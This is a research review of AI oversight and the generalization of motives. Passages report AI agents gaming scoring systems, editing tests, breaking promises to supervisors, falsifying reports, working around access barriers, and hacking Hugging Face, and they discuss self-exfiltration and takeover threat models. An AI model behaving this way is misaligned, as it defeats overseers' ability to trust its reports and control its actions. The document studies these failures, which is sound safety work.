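Two common proposals for scalable oversight try to replace one hard judgement with easier ones. *Decomposition* splits a question into parts that people can judge, then combines the answers. In *debate*, AI systems argue for opposing answers, so a person may have to judge only the point that decides the dispute. Carlsmith doubts that either would let a large team of ordinary online workers evaluate new string theory research, but expects AI assistance to work better when the research is only as advanced as that of top human experts.

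Bowkis and colleagues also raise the difficulty of combining the answers. Suppose ten people each check one of the ten studies described above. Even if each correctly reports that a scheming model has a 55% chance of passing, an assessor who multiplies their answers will still arrive at a risk of 0.25%.

A debater could expose the mistake by pointing out the shared theory. The judge would then have to decide how likely the theory is to be wrong. An answer of 1% implies a risk of 1.1%, 10% implies 9.2%, and 30% implies 23%. The debater would have raised the right question, but the final estimate would depend almost entirely on the judge's opinion of the theory.

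### Weak teachers and strong students

Another hope is that a capable model will learn to do a task correctly even from imperfect grades. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, using a weak model in place of a human supervisor. They trained the weak model on correct answers, then trained a strong model on the weak model's answers, including its mistakes. For comparison, they trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers. Their measure was the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), a ratio like the one Hase and colleagues used for easy and hard examples. It is 0 if the strong model does no better than the weak model that supervised it, and 1 if it matches the copy trained on correct answers.

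When GPT-4 was the student and the teacher was at about the level of the much older GPT-2, the PGR on language tasks was typically about 0.5. It rose to nearly 0.8 when training also encouraged the student to make confident predictions. Results were much worse when the student had to learn which chatbot answers people prefer, although that is the task most like judging fuzzy work.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a student model that is right 60% of the time can reach 75% by learning from a teacher that is right 70% of the time. One explanation is that each knows things the other doesn't. If so, this kind of training should help least where a model shares its supervisors' misconceptions, and human supervisors' misconceptions are common in the text that models learn from.

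Burns and colleagues also warn that the experiment may be easier than the real problem. Future models will probably be good at predicting human behaviour, so they may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a weak model's. GPT-4 had also learned from text written by people who could do the experiment's tasks. No such text exists for superhuman tasks, so superhuman answers may be harder to draw out of a model.

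### AI agents work on the same problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026) examines whether AI agents can find better ways to train a strong model with a weak teacher. Two researchers first spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a task about which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

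The gains transferred only partly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method had a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the leading methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect they drew out the model's own preferences poorly, because they tried only one simple way of doing so.

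The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so some changed a single answer, resubmitted and learned from the new score which answer was correct. When the task was to judge whether code worked, some ran the code and ignored the weak teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries.

A program can calculate the PGR only because researchers know the correct answers. Anthropic hopes methods found this way could later help train models to judge fuzzier research. Developers would first need to know whether the methods still work on questions without known answers. The methods transferred unevenly even between tasks with known answers, which is a reason for caution.

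Agents that had to improve scores on several tests at once found methods that transferred better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and giving in to users' mistaken beliefs. For each kind, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five tests, while the researchers kept another test hidden. The top-scoring method improved the hidden score in all ten cases, and selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not generalize.

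In another trial, Chen and colleagues used an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model can therefore improve a stronger one's measured behaviour. But the agent was trying to raise the model's score on that same audit, so the score doesn't show how the model would behave elsewhere.

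These experiments suggest that developers should use a varied set of proxies. They don't confirm the link between proxies and real work that a safety assessment needs, because they measured results only with a hidden test. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

### Questions with hidden answers

Researchers can study hard-to-evaluate work by using questions whose answers they know but the judges don't. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking non-specialists to judge work in a field where experts can supply the answer. Researchers can then compare non-specialists who have AI help with those who don't, to see whether the help brings their judgments closer to the experts'. This works only for questions that experts can answer reliably.

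Researchers can also get answers from completed projects. They can give a model the notes and code from a project that finished after the model's training text ends, then compare the model's conclusions with what the project eventually found. Bowkis and colleagues propose using such projects to compare training proxies.

For the honesty proxy, researchers could collect old honesty tests, including some that later turned out to be faulty. They could train copies of an older model to predict the results of other tests, stop training each copy at a different level of accuracy, and ask each one which of the collected tests are faulty. If the better predictors also found more faults, that would be some evidence that the two skills are linked. To check separately whether agents combine evidence properly, researchers could have them forecast groups of related events with known outcomes.

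Leike recommends planting flaws to test whether AI helps reviewers find them. Researchers take a real piece of work, make a second version with a subtle error, and show each reviewer only one of the two, with or without AI help. In one such experiment, on written summaries, people found more flaws when they could read a model's critiques. A member of Leike's audience pointed out that an AI might learn to recognize altered text without understanding the error, so the planted flaws have to look natural.

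All these tests rely on errors that someone has noticed or deliberately introduced. If every expert shares a misconception, the answer key contains it too, and a model that repeats it gets full marks.

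## What motives carry over from graded training to ungraded work

A subtle error in a safety study written by a model may be an honest mistake, or the model may have written whatever it expected reviewers to approve. More practice could fix the honest mistakes, but practice graded by the same reviewers could also strengthen the model's habit of seeking approval.

In 2021 Richard Ngo and Paul Christiano argued about which motives a model would carry from graded training into work that nobody can grade in time. Both expected developers to train largely on tasks with quick feedback and rely on generalization for slower ones. Ngo thought models would probably carry over a general habit of following instructions. Christiano thought they might just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly.

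If a city asks an AI to reduce crime, a system motivated to follow instructions tries to prevent burglaries, while one motivated by high ratings can also make burglaries harder to report, because either approach lowers the official figures.

### Three questions from 2021

Ngo divided the disagreement into three questions: what data developers will have, how models will generalize from it, and how well people will be able to tell when a model is doing the wrong thing.

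Christiano expected more training on long-range tasks than Ngo did. He thought developers could realistically collect 10,000 past examples of one-year plans, and that a moderate amount of such data might greatly improve a model that had learned on short tasks. Ngo replied that a model needs stable motives before it can learn from rewards that arrive so late, and he doubted there would be enough of this training to change those motives much.

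Ngo pointed out that a model reads its instructions but doesn't have to see its reward. Early in training it may not have the concept of a reward, and it isn't yet good at fooling people, so trying to do what people ask is a natural way to score well. Christiano answered that models were already responding to quirks in how people labelled their data, and that a model that ignored what its graders cared about would probably score worse in training.

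Ngo's strongest point, on the third question, was that people can put thousands of times as much effort into judging a single deployed system as into each piece of training feedback. Training requires too much feedback for each piece to get that scrutiny, but thousands of researchers might study a deployed system's effects for years. A model that had learned only to please quick raters would have no particular reason to do well in those studies. If a model did well in them without having trained on them, that would rule out the simplest kind of rating-seeking.

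Christiano thought two kinds of badly motivated model would pass such a test. One might want high ratings from whoever was evaluating it, including the researchers. The other might have unrelated goals and behave well because that helped it gain influence. Either model would look good for years, so developers couldn't train for good motives directly or find out which training methods produced them.

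He also expected developers to try several methods and keep whichever did best in the long evaluations, which would turn the evaluations into a kind of training. Ngo thought this would have only a weak effect because it is so slow. By Ord's way of counting, choosing the best of ten systems after a one-year trial provides at most 3.3 bits of information, which is very little for teaching a model to deceive its evaluators.

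Neither claimed to be certain. Christiano would defend a lower bound of 25% or 50% on the chance that people could get good generalization if they really tried, and an upper bound of 50% or 75%. He was more hopeful about a series of short steps, in which each model only has to stay helpful while becoming moderately more capable, and then helps train the next.

### When the grader and the user want different things

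Researchers can only tell a reward-seeking model from a helpful one when what the grader rewards conflicts with what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders.

They could have described the grader's wishes in the prompt, but a capable model may recognize this as a test. When they showed GPT-5.5 a conflict between a grader and a user, it did so and gave the user's preferred answer. So they changed the beliefs through training on invented documents:

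1. They chose a harmless feature of computer code, such as whether it uses single or double quotation marks.
2. They had a language model write about 4,600 memos, articles and other documents about a grader that rewards single quotes, and a similar number about users who prefer double quotes. The documents never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the model couldn't simply copy its behaviour.
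3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and compared how often each used single quotes.

The users' opposing preference is essential. In early trials without one, models that learned what one party wanted often assumed that others wanted it too, so a switch to single quotes could have been an attempt to please the users.

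Let $R_1$ be the rate of single quotes when the grader prefers them and the users don't, and $R_2$ the rate when the preferences are swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

The measure is positive if the model sides with the grader and zero if the swap makes no difference. It uses odds instead of percentages because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can move only a few percentage points further in that direction.

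Højmark and colleagues tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please a grader, users and OpenAI's leadership, respectively. It usually identified the party each model had been trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four sets of tasks, perhaps because the original model already favored the grader.

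They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one RL run that included no safety training. For each version they trained 36 copies, covering three features of code and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three. Results for the pairings without the grader changed much less during the run, so training had done more than make the model generally responsive to invented documents. The shift toward the grader was large on short programming problems and much less certain on longer agentic exercises.

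A further experiment tested honesty instead of the use of quotation marks. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the task without that tool. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

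| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise ($\Delta \approx 0.75$) and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68 ($\Delta \approx 4.2$). In one attempt that Højmark and colleagues picked as an illustration, the late version recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, called its own plan deception, and carried it out. The same pattern appeared in a second task, where the model could succeed only by falsifying regulatory reports.

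When both versions believed that honesty earned the reward, the late version kept its promise more often. A developer who tested them only under that belief would conclude that training had made the model more honest.

These results give each side of the 2021 argument some support. The early version's weak response to the grader fits Ngo's expectation that models start out without much interest in rewards. But as training continued, the motives moved in the direction Christiano feared. The evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from versions that had not yet had safety training. Christiano's two bad outcomes were a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake and one that wants it in order to gain influence, and the method cannot distinguish between them.

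Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. They measured how far the rate of one coding style moved towards the grader's preference when the preferences were swapped. After the training, this shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so learning to cheat in one way seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

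### When no grader is in sight

Much of the work this report covers has no grader. Christiano and Højmark et al. both point out that a model that aims only to score well with its grader then has no defined goal. It might fall back on ordinary helpfulness, act as if it were being graded, or do something else.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including tasks that were badly built or impossible to complete honestly. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on many other graded tasks. On tasks that had nothing to do with grading or hacking, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, including by refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling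 it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

Earlier research had found a broader effect. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it then recommended theft and violence to people who asked how to make money. Hacker Opus's bad habits, by contrast, were confined to tasks that looked graded. That is reassuring for ordinary conversations but less so for long professional jobs, because many of them contain something that resembles a grader. An AI chief executive could treat its bank balance or its board as the thing to satisfy, and an AI safety researcher could do the same with its reviewers.

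A model's written reasoning doesn't always show whether it thinks it is being graded. Højmark and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5% of the sampled attempts, it found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training scores, so the model was relying at least partly on that representation.

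### Why variety could make motives worse

Earlier cases gave developers good reasons to train on varied tasks. Practice on many kinds of office work improved a model's programming, and AI agents that had to raise several safety scores at once found methods that transferred better. But variety may also affect which motives a model learns.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking.

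*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a related approach that borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let $s(a)$ be 1 if an output $a$ has some trait, such as reasoning about the grader, and 0 if it doesn't. Let $w(a)$ be the output's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. The average of $w$ is 1, so the share $T$ of outputs with the trait changes by

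$$T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}} = \mathbb{E}\big[(w-1)\,s\big] = \operatorname{Cov}(w,s).$$

A trait therefore spreads if training reinforces the outputs that have it, even if the trait didn't cause them to succeed. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, perhaps simply because they are longer and more careful, while the others succeed 40% of the time. If each round of training scales an attempt's probability in proportion to its success rate, the share of attempts with such reasoning grows to 14% after one round and 56% after six.

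In *Trait Hitchhiking*'s simulations, the reward depended on the quality of each answer, and the trait was only correlated with quality. The equation closely tracked the trait's growth. A trait that appeared in none of the possible answers could not spread, no matter how well it would have scored. This probably doesn't protect models that have read a lot about AI training, because they can already reason about graders.

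The equation holds by definition, so it doesn't explain why variety should matter, but a simple example can. Suppose a model is at first 100 times as likely to use a trick that works in only one environment as it is to reason about its grader. Each round of practice doubles the weight of reasoning about the grader in any environment, but doubles the weight of the trick only in the environment where it works. The developer can run eight rounds in total.

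| Environments | Rounds in each | Growth of each local trick | Growth of grader reasoning | Grader reasoning compared with local trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 256-fold | 256-fold | 0.01 times as likely |
| 2 | 4 | 16-fold | 256-fold | 0.16 times |
| 4 | 2 | 4-fold | 256-fold | 0.64 times |
| 8 | 1 | 2-fold | 256-fold | 1.28 times |

*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a more careful toy model, reaches a similar conclusion. If reward-seeking is rarer at the start, more variety can still make it dominant by the end. The relationship is roughly a power law, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability of reward-seeking multiplies the required variety by about the same factor.

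A commenter on *Physics of RL* noted that arithmetic also works across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of reading instructions carefully and checking one's work. The table would look the same with "doing what the user asked" in place of "grader reasoning". Varied environments favor all general strategies over narrow tricks. Many of those tricks are ways of cheating, so variety can improve a model's motives as well as its skill.

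Whether honest work or reward-seeking gains more then depends largely on the graders. Suppose both strategies pass 60% of tasks that have sound tests. With perfect graders, neither would gain on the other. But if 2% of tasks have faulty tests that only cheating can pass, honest work succeeds 58.8% of the time and reward-seeking 60.8%. If training again favours each strategy in proportion to its success, reward-seeking grows by about 3.4% relative to honest work in each round, which compounds to a 28-fold increase after 100 rounds.

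This makes the conflict between skill and motives partly practical. A developer who builds 10,000 environments instead of 100 has less time to check each for faults, so a larger share may reward cheating. Automatic screening, like *Tev*'s 14 attempts to cheat, can reduce faults but won't catch those nobody thought to test for. Another method, *inoculation prompting*, gives the model permission during training to do what the faulty grader rewards, so that exploiting the fault is no longer disobedient. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy that can still generalize badly.

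More variety also can't expose a reward-seeker if all the new graders are accurate, because the model will do what they reward. Developers usually correct a model that has learned the wrong lesson by adding examples where the right and wrong lessons lead to different behaviour. Here the grader would have to penalize the model for trying to satisfy it, and a model that correctly predicts the penalty will avoid it. Ngo's long evaluations, which are kept out of training, therefore remain useful, at least against models that have learned to satisfy only particular kinds of grader.

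The prediction about variety needs a direct test, because the o3 results come from successive stages of one run and don't separate the effect of variety from the effect of more training. Developers could train two copies of a model with equal computing power, one on a few kinds of task and one on many, with the same share of faulty graders in each set. They could then measure both using Højmark and colleagues' method.

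### Teaching reasons instead of cases

Developers also train models specifically to behave well, and this training has to generalize too. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov et al. at Anthropic compared several methods for this training on older Claude models. The most direct method, training on cases like those in a test of misconduct, improved the score on that test but made no difference on separate audits of the model's behaviour.

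The effects of other training methods carried over further. When Kutasov et al. trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, its own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The test differed considerably from the training, because the model faced the temptation itself instead of advising someone else. It also helped to train models on stories about AIs that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how Claude should act and why.

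One explanation is that a model can pass familiar cases by learning which answer the test rewards, but to give good advice it must work out what makes an action right or wrong. Højmark and colleagues mention an earlier study that fits this explanation, in which training against scheming carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders during training. If alignment training only teaches a model what people reward in certain settings, there is little reason for the lesson to apply elsewhere.

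Kutasov et al. used older models, and newer ones may pay more attention to graders. A misconduct rate of zero on fictional dilemmas also doesn't show how a model would behave in the tenth week of a real project. Researchers could learn more from the model that had practised giving advice if they used invented documents to teach it that its grader rewards dishonesty. If it stayed honest, its good conduct would not depend on what it thought earned a reward.

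In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The earlier experiments showed that training can generalize well, but they also found that the most obvious kind stayed narrow, so they are consistent with frequent failures in practice. A developer who has found a promising method still has to check each time whether it worked outside the situations used in training.

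### Cheating by released models

Models already on the market differ widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in which AI agents could pass a check without doing the task properly.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
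| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that capable agents can be trained without making them cheat often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that Gray Swan wants rates very close to zero, because agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day. If a long project offers 100 opportunities and the risk at each is independent, an agent with a cheating rate of 0.8% has a 55% chance of cheating at least once, and an agent with a rate of 4.1% has a chance of over 98%.

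But you can't tell from a model's cheating rate why it cheats. A model that cheats often may have picked up a few narrow habits, such as skipping tests that fail, without caring about graders in general. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says the misconduct of current models is still somewhat incoherent but increasingly resembles a general drive to do well in training and evaluations. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would lead a model to do equally well in training, so even consistent cheating has more than one possible explanation.

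A low rate of cheating is just as ambiguous, because the model may care about doing the work honestly, or it may have recognized the test and concluded that cheating would count against it. OpenAI notes that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results.

Researchers would learn more from Gray Swan's scenarios if they also varied what the models believed about the check. Two models that each cheat in 4% of runs might behave differently once they learn that the grader ignores cheating. If one still cheated in 4% of runs and the other in 60%, the first would be the safer choice for work that nobody can check.

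## Actions too dangerous to rehearse

An AI system that will run a country's power grid has to train somewhere safer, such as a simulator. It then has to run the real grid correctly on its first attempt, because one serious mistake could cause a blackout.

In his 2022 MIRI essay "AGI Ruin", Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this reasoning to an AI capable enough to kill everyone if it has the wrong goals. A failure in its most important use could leave no chance to try again, so its safe behaviour has to carry over to conditions that never came up in training.

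### Four obstacles to rehearsal

Part of the problem is that repeating such actions is expensive. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a developer needs about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. Nobody can afford 3,000 attempts to build a new kind of nanotechnology, Yudkowsky's usual example, let alone the million that training might take. A system that succeeds at such a task must therefore have skills that generalize far beyond its training.

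Even an attempt that takes few resources may be impossible because of the *danger of failure*. Developers normally let a system act, look at the result and correct the system. They can't do this if the system's actions kill or deceive them, so they have to train it while it is too weak to do serious harm. Yudkowsky thinks the threshold for serious harm is low, because a system much smarter than people might manipulate them just through the text they read.

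A more capable system also has new options. A bookkeeping AI that doesn't know how to break into a bank's computers can have a spotless record without ever having turned down the chance. Once it learns how, its earlier record is weak evidence of what it will do.

Some *problems appear only at higher capability*. Yudkowsky's example is a system that behaves well in order to deceive its developers, which requires it to understand them. If this is about the middle problem in the sequence, developers still have half of the problems ahead of them when they first see it. They can try to provoke the later ones early in small experiments, but they have to foresee them, reproduce them and find solutions that still work on a stronger system. A real opportunity to overpower the developers may be the hardest thing to reproduce, because a system that has one is already dangerous. Yudkowsky also expects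 capability to grow in bursts, so several problems could appear together.

### What perfect grading would solve

In earlier cases, unreliable graders caused much of the trouble. Here, even a perfect grader would not solve the problem if it could grade only completed actions, because it would score the blackout correctly only after it had happened. A grader that could perfectly judge *proposed* actions would help much more.

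| Obstacle | Perfect grades for completed actions | Perfect grades for proposed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of repetition | Remains | Mostly disappears, because nobody has to carry out the action |
| Danger of failure | Remains | Disappears if the system can act only through the grader |
| New options | Remain | Remain in training, but the grader can block bad choices in use |
| Problems that appear only at higher capability | Remain | Remain in training, but the grader can block the resulting actions in use |

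Even this grader can judge only what a system proposes. A weak system in training won't think of the plans a stronger one would, so it gets no practice at rejecting them. The developer would therefore have to keep the grader in place once the system is in use and make sure the system couldn't get around it.

Yudkowsky doubts that people could do the grader's job. He argues that they could foresee all the effects of a system's plan only if the system were much weaker than they are in the relevant field. He compares human graders to someone in the thirteenth century who studies an air conditioner's design and still can't tell why the air comes out cold.

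### An AI that learns on the job

The argument so far assumes that a system stops changing when training ends. In *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, Gillen and Barnett (2024) argue that this can't be true of an AI that does new science. Scientists on the Manhattan Project had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random samples to estimate quantities too hard to calculate directly. An AI working on a project of that size would likewise need facts and skills that nobody had when its developers trained it.

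People could decide what the AI learns, but they would need to understand both the research problem and the gaps in the AI's knowledge. Gillen and Barnett expect this to slow the work to roughly human speed. If people approved whatever the AI asked to learn, the AI would in effect be deciding for itself what it learns.

New knowledge can change how a system behaves even if its goals stay the same. Suppose an AI is learning to solve puzzles and could cheat by hacking the program that checks its answers. Its developers catch and penalize every attempt. The AI might learn not to want to cheat, or it might learn the false belief that hacking the checker doesn't work. It would behave the same way in training in either case, but if it learned the false belief and later discovers the mistake, it may start cheating. The experiments with o3 showed that beliefs can have large effects on behaviour.

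Training might also leave an AI's goal unchanged and add a reflex that blocks certain actions. An AI that wants to make money might learn to reject anything that looks like theft, then later find that it can pay someone else to steal. Or an AI might take its goals from the instructions it reads, which works on short tasks but could go wrong when it reads thousands of documents over several months and mistakes a passage in one of them for an instruction. Gillen and Barnett think a system whose goals shifted in this way would most likely stop working, but it would be dangerous if it remained competent.

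They argue that any one of these failures would be enough to give an AI the wrong goals, but they offer no measurements of how often each happens. Researchers could start with the false belief by training a model not to hack its checker, teaching it through unrelated documents that hacking works, and seeing whether it starts hacking again.

### Whether skill carries over further than good conduct

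Yudkowsky also claims that once a system's skills begin to generalize far, they generalize further than its alignment does. He argues mainly that the world corrects mistaken beliefs but not mistaken goals. An engineer with a false theory of flight builds aircraft that crash, but nothing corrects a system whose goal differs from the intended one only in situations outside its training. He adds that good reasoning has a fairly simple core that works almost everywhere, and that alignment has no equally simple core for training to find.

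His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people never came to pursue that as their goal. Their skills carried over from prehistoric life to moon landings, and they used those skills to invent contraception. Yudkowsky notes that human behaviour diverged from what selection favoured late and quickly, well after the invention of farming.

Yudkowsky considers this the only known case in which such a process produced general intelligence. One case can show that skill may develop without the matching goals, but not how often this happens. Unlike natural selection, developers can also choose the training examples, test for a particular fault and retrain the system when they find it. Yudkowsky expects such objections and thinks critics are too quick to dismiss the only known example.

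Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a small experiment that fits the claim. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to jump over gaps and avoid enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and by the end the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still jumped and dodged skilfully but pursued the wrong goal, ignoring the coin and running to the right-hand wall. Nothing in training had distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the wall. Varying the coin's position would have done so, and a game's developers can easily do that.

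A recent test of language models points the other way. In summer 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. OpenAI then built a test from very hard hacking problems in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a target. As bait, it planted extra pieces of text in the surrounding test system, which the model was not supposed to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol seriously attacked the bait in 55.4% of attempts and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra had plenty of reason to look for a shortcut, since it solved only 1.3% of the assigned problems.

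OpenAI had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in Astra's other training tasks but had not trained it on this kind of bait. The result is evidence that restraint can carry over to an unfamiliar temptation, unless Astra recognized the bait as a test. But in another new test, where the model ran into barriers such as an access-denied error, Astra still looked for a way around them in 19% of attempts, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

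CoinRun and the bait test each compare training with only one new situation, which is too little to establish a general rule in either direction. To test Yudkowsky's claim, researchers would have to move tasks away from training conditions in stages and measure skill and conduct at each stage to see which fails first.

### Rehearsing dangerous decisions on paper

Developers can try to fill gaps in training that could give an agent the wrong goal. In *Broadening the training set for alignment*, Seth Herd proposes training models on a wide range of imagined high-stakes decisions. In one, a user argues convincingly that the model must copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. In another, a strong argument leads to the conclusion that the model's real goal differs from the one in its instructions. In a third, the model infers that it could influence the people around it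 to run the world in a way almost everyone would prefer.

Herd would also vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the setting and the length of the conversation. These scenarios would make up only a small share of training, so they might add little to its cost. Because nobody carries out the decisions, the method largely avoids both the cost of repetition and the danger of failure. The remaining problem is that an imagined opportunity differs from a real one. Yudkowsky expects training against small-scale imitations to produce patches that fail in a much more capable system.

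Developers also have to think of a scenario before they can include it in training, and Plaut points out that no training set can cover everything. His example is a robot trained to make coffee on an uncluttered surface. If someone later puts a vase there, nothing in the robot's training indicates whether breaking it is bad. Developers can add vases to the training, but the robot will still encounter other objects that they didn't include.

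Herd also warns that a model might reject training that contradicts its other training. If a company trains a model to seek power in most of its tasks, then trains it to say that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power, a model that reasons well might notice the contradiction and decide that the second lesson was false. Broader training should work better when it agrees with everything else the model has learned. Herd sees broader training as one method among several and notes that little research has directly tested it on alignment.

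### Moving in short steps

In his exchange with Ngo, Christiano agreed with researchers at MIRI that good behaviour would probably become distorted if it had to generalize without limit. He had more hope for short steps, with each model helping to train a slightly more capable one. He drew a comparison with animal breeding, which he thought could plausibly produce animals with a general tendency to be helpful, though it would be difficult.

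Short steps still add up. If there are ten and each has a 95% chance of preserving good behaviour, independently of the others, the chance that all ten succeed is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

The assumption of independence matters a lot. The overall chance of success is 95% if a single hidden flaw would ruin every step and nothing else can go wrong, but 50% if the failures never coincide. Successive models share training methods and overseers, so their failures probably tend to coincide, which would put the chance above 60%. But a model with bad motives also helps to train and check its successor, so one failure can make the next more likely and harder to notice. We can avoid assuming independence by taking 95% to be each step's chance of success *given that all the earlier steps succeeded*. The overall chance is then 60%.

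People can improve the odds by finding and repairing failures before the next step. If they repair nine out of ten failures, each step succeeds 99.5% of the time, and all ten steps succeed about 95% of the time.

Making the steps shorter helps only if halving a step's size cuts its risk by more than half. Suppose developers replace the ten steps with twenty half-sized ones. If each carries half the risk, the chance of completing them all safely is still about 60%. If each carries a quarter of the risk, the chance rises to 78%. Christiano's plan therefore depends on small changes being disproportionately safe, and nobody has measured whether they are.

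Yudkowsky's argument also suggests a limit to the method. However gradually capability grows, one model will be the first that could successfully overpower its developers. That model may be only slightly more capable than the one before it, yet have far more options. But systems may misbehave long before they reach that point. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were far from able to overpower OpenAI, and their behaviour gave the company a warning it could use.

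### Learning only from mistakes people survive

OpenAI could learn from the Hugging Face incident because the damage was limited. Online learning always depends on the damage being limited, because it teaches a system what to avoid only after something has gone wrong.

Plaut illustrates the limit with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has to choose between two actions it knows nothing about. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a reward of 0. The agent can learn which is which only by choosing, and it can't undo a wrong choice. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake.

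A low rate of mistakes may be good enough when people can repair the damage. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, a monitoring system flagged GPT-6 Astra for serious misconduct 34 times, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious flags. A company might be able to restore deleted files or change a stolen password 630 times, but it couldn't recover from a single mistake that destroyed it.

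Plaut's answer is to train agents to recognize unfamiliar situations and ask a mentor what to do. With colleagues, he proved that there is a learning method for which

$$\frac{\text{regret after } T \text{ steps}}{T} \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\text{requests for help after } T \text{ steps}}{T} \to 0$$

as $T$ grows. *Regret* is the amount of reward by which the agent falls short of the mentor. The agent therefore comes to do almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even in a world with irreparable mistakes. To do this, it must be able to measure exactly how much a new situation differs from familiar ones, and lessons must carry over between similar situations. It also needs a mentor who knows the right action, and for a superhuman task there may be none.

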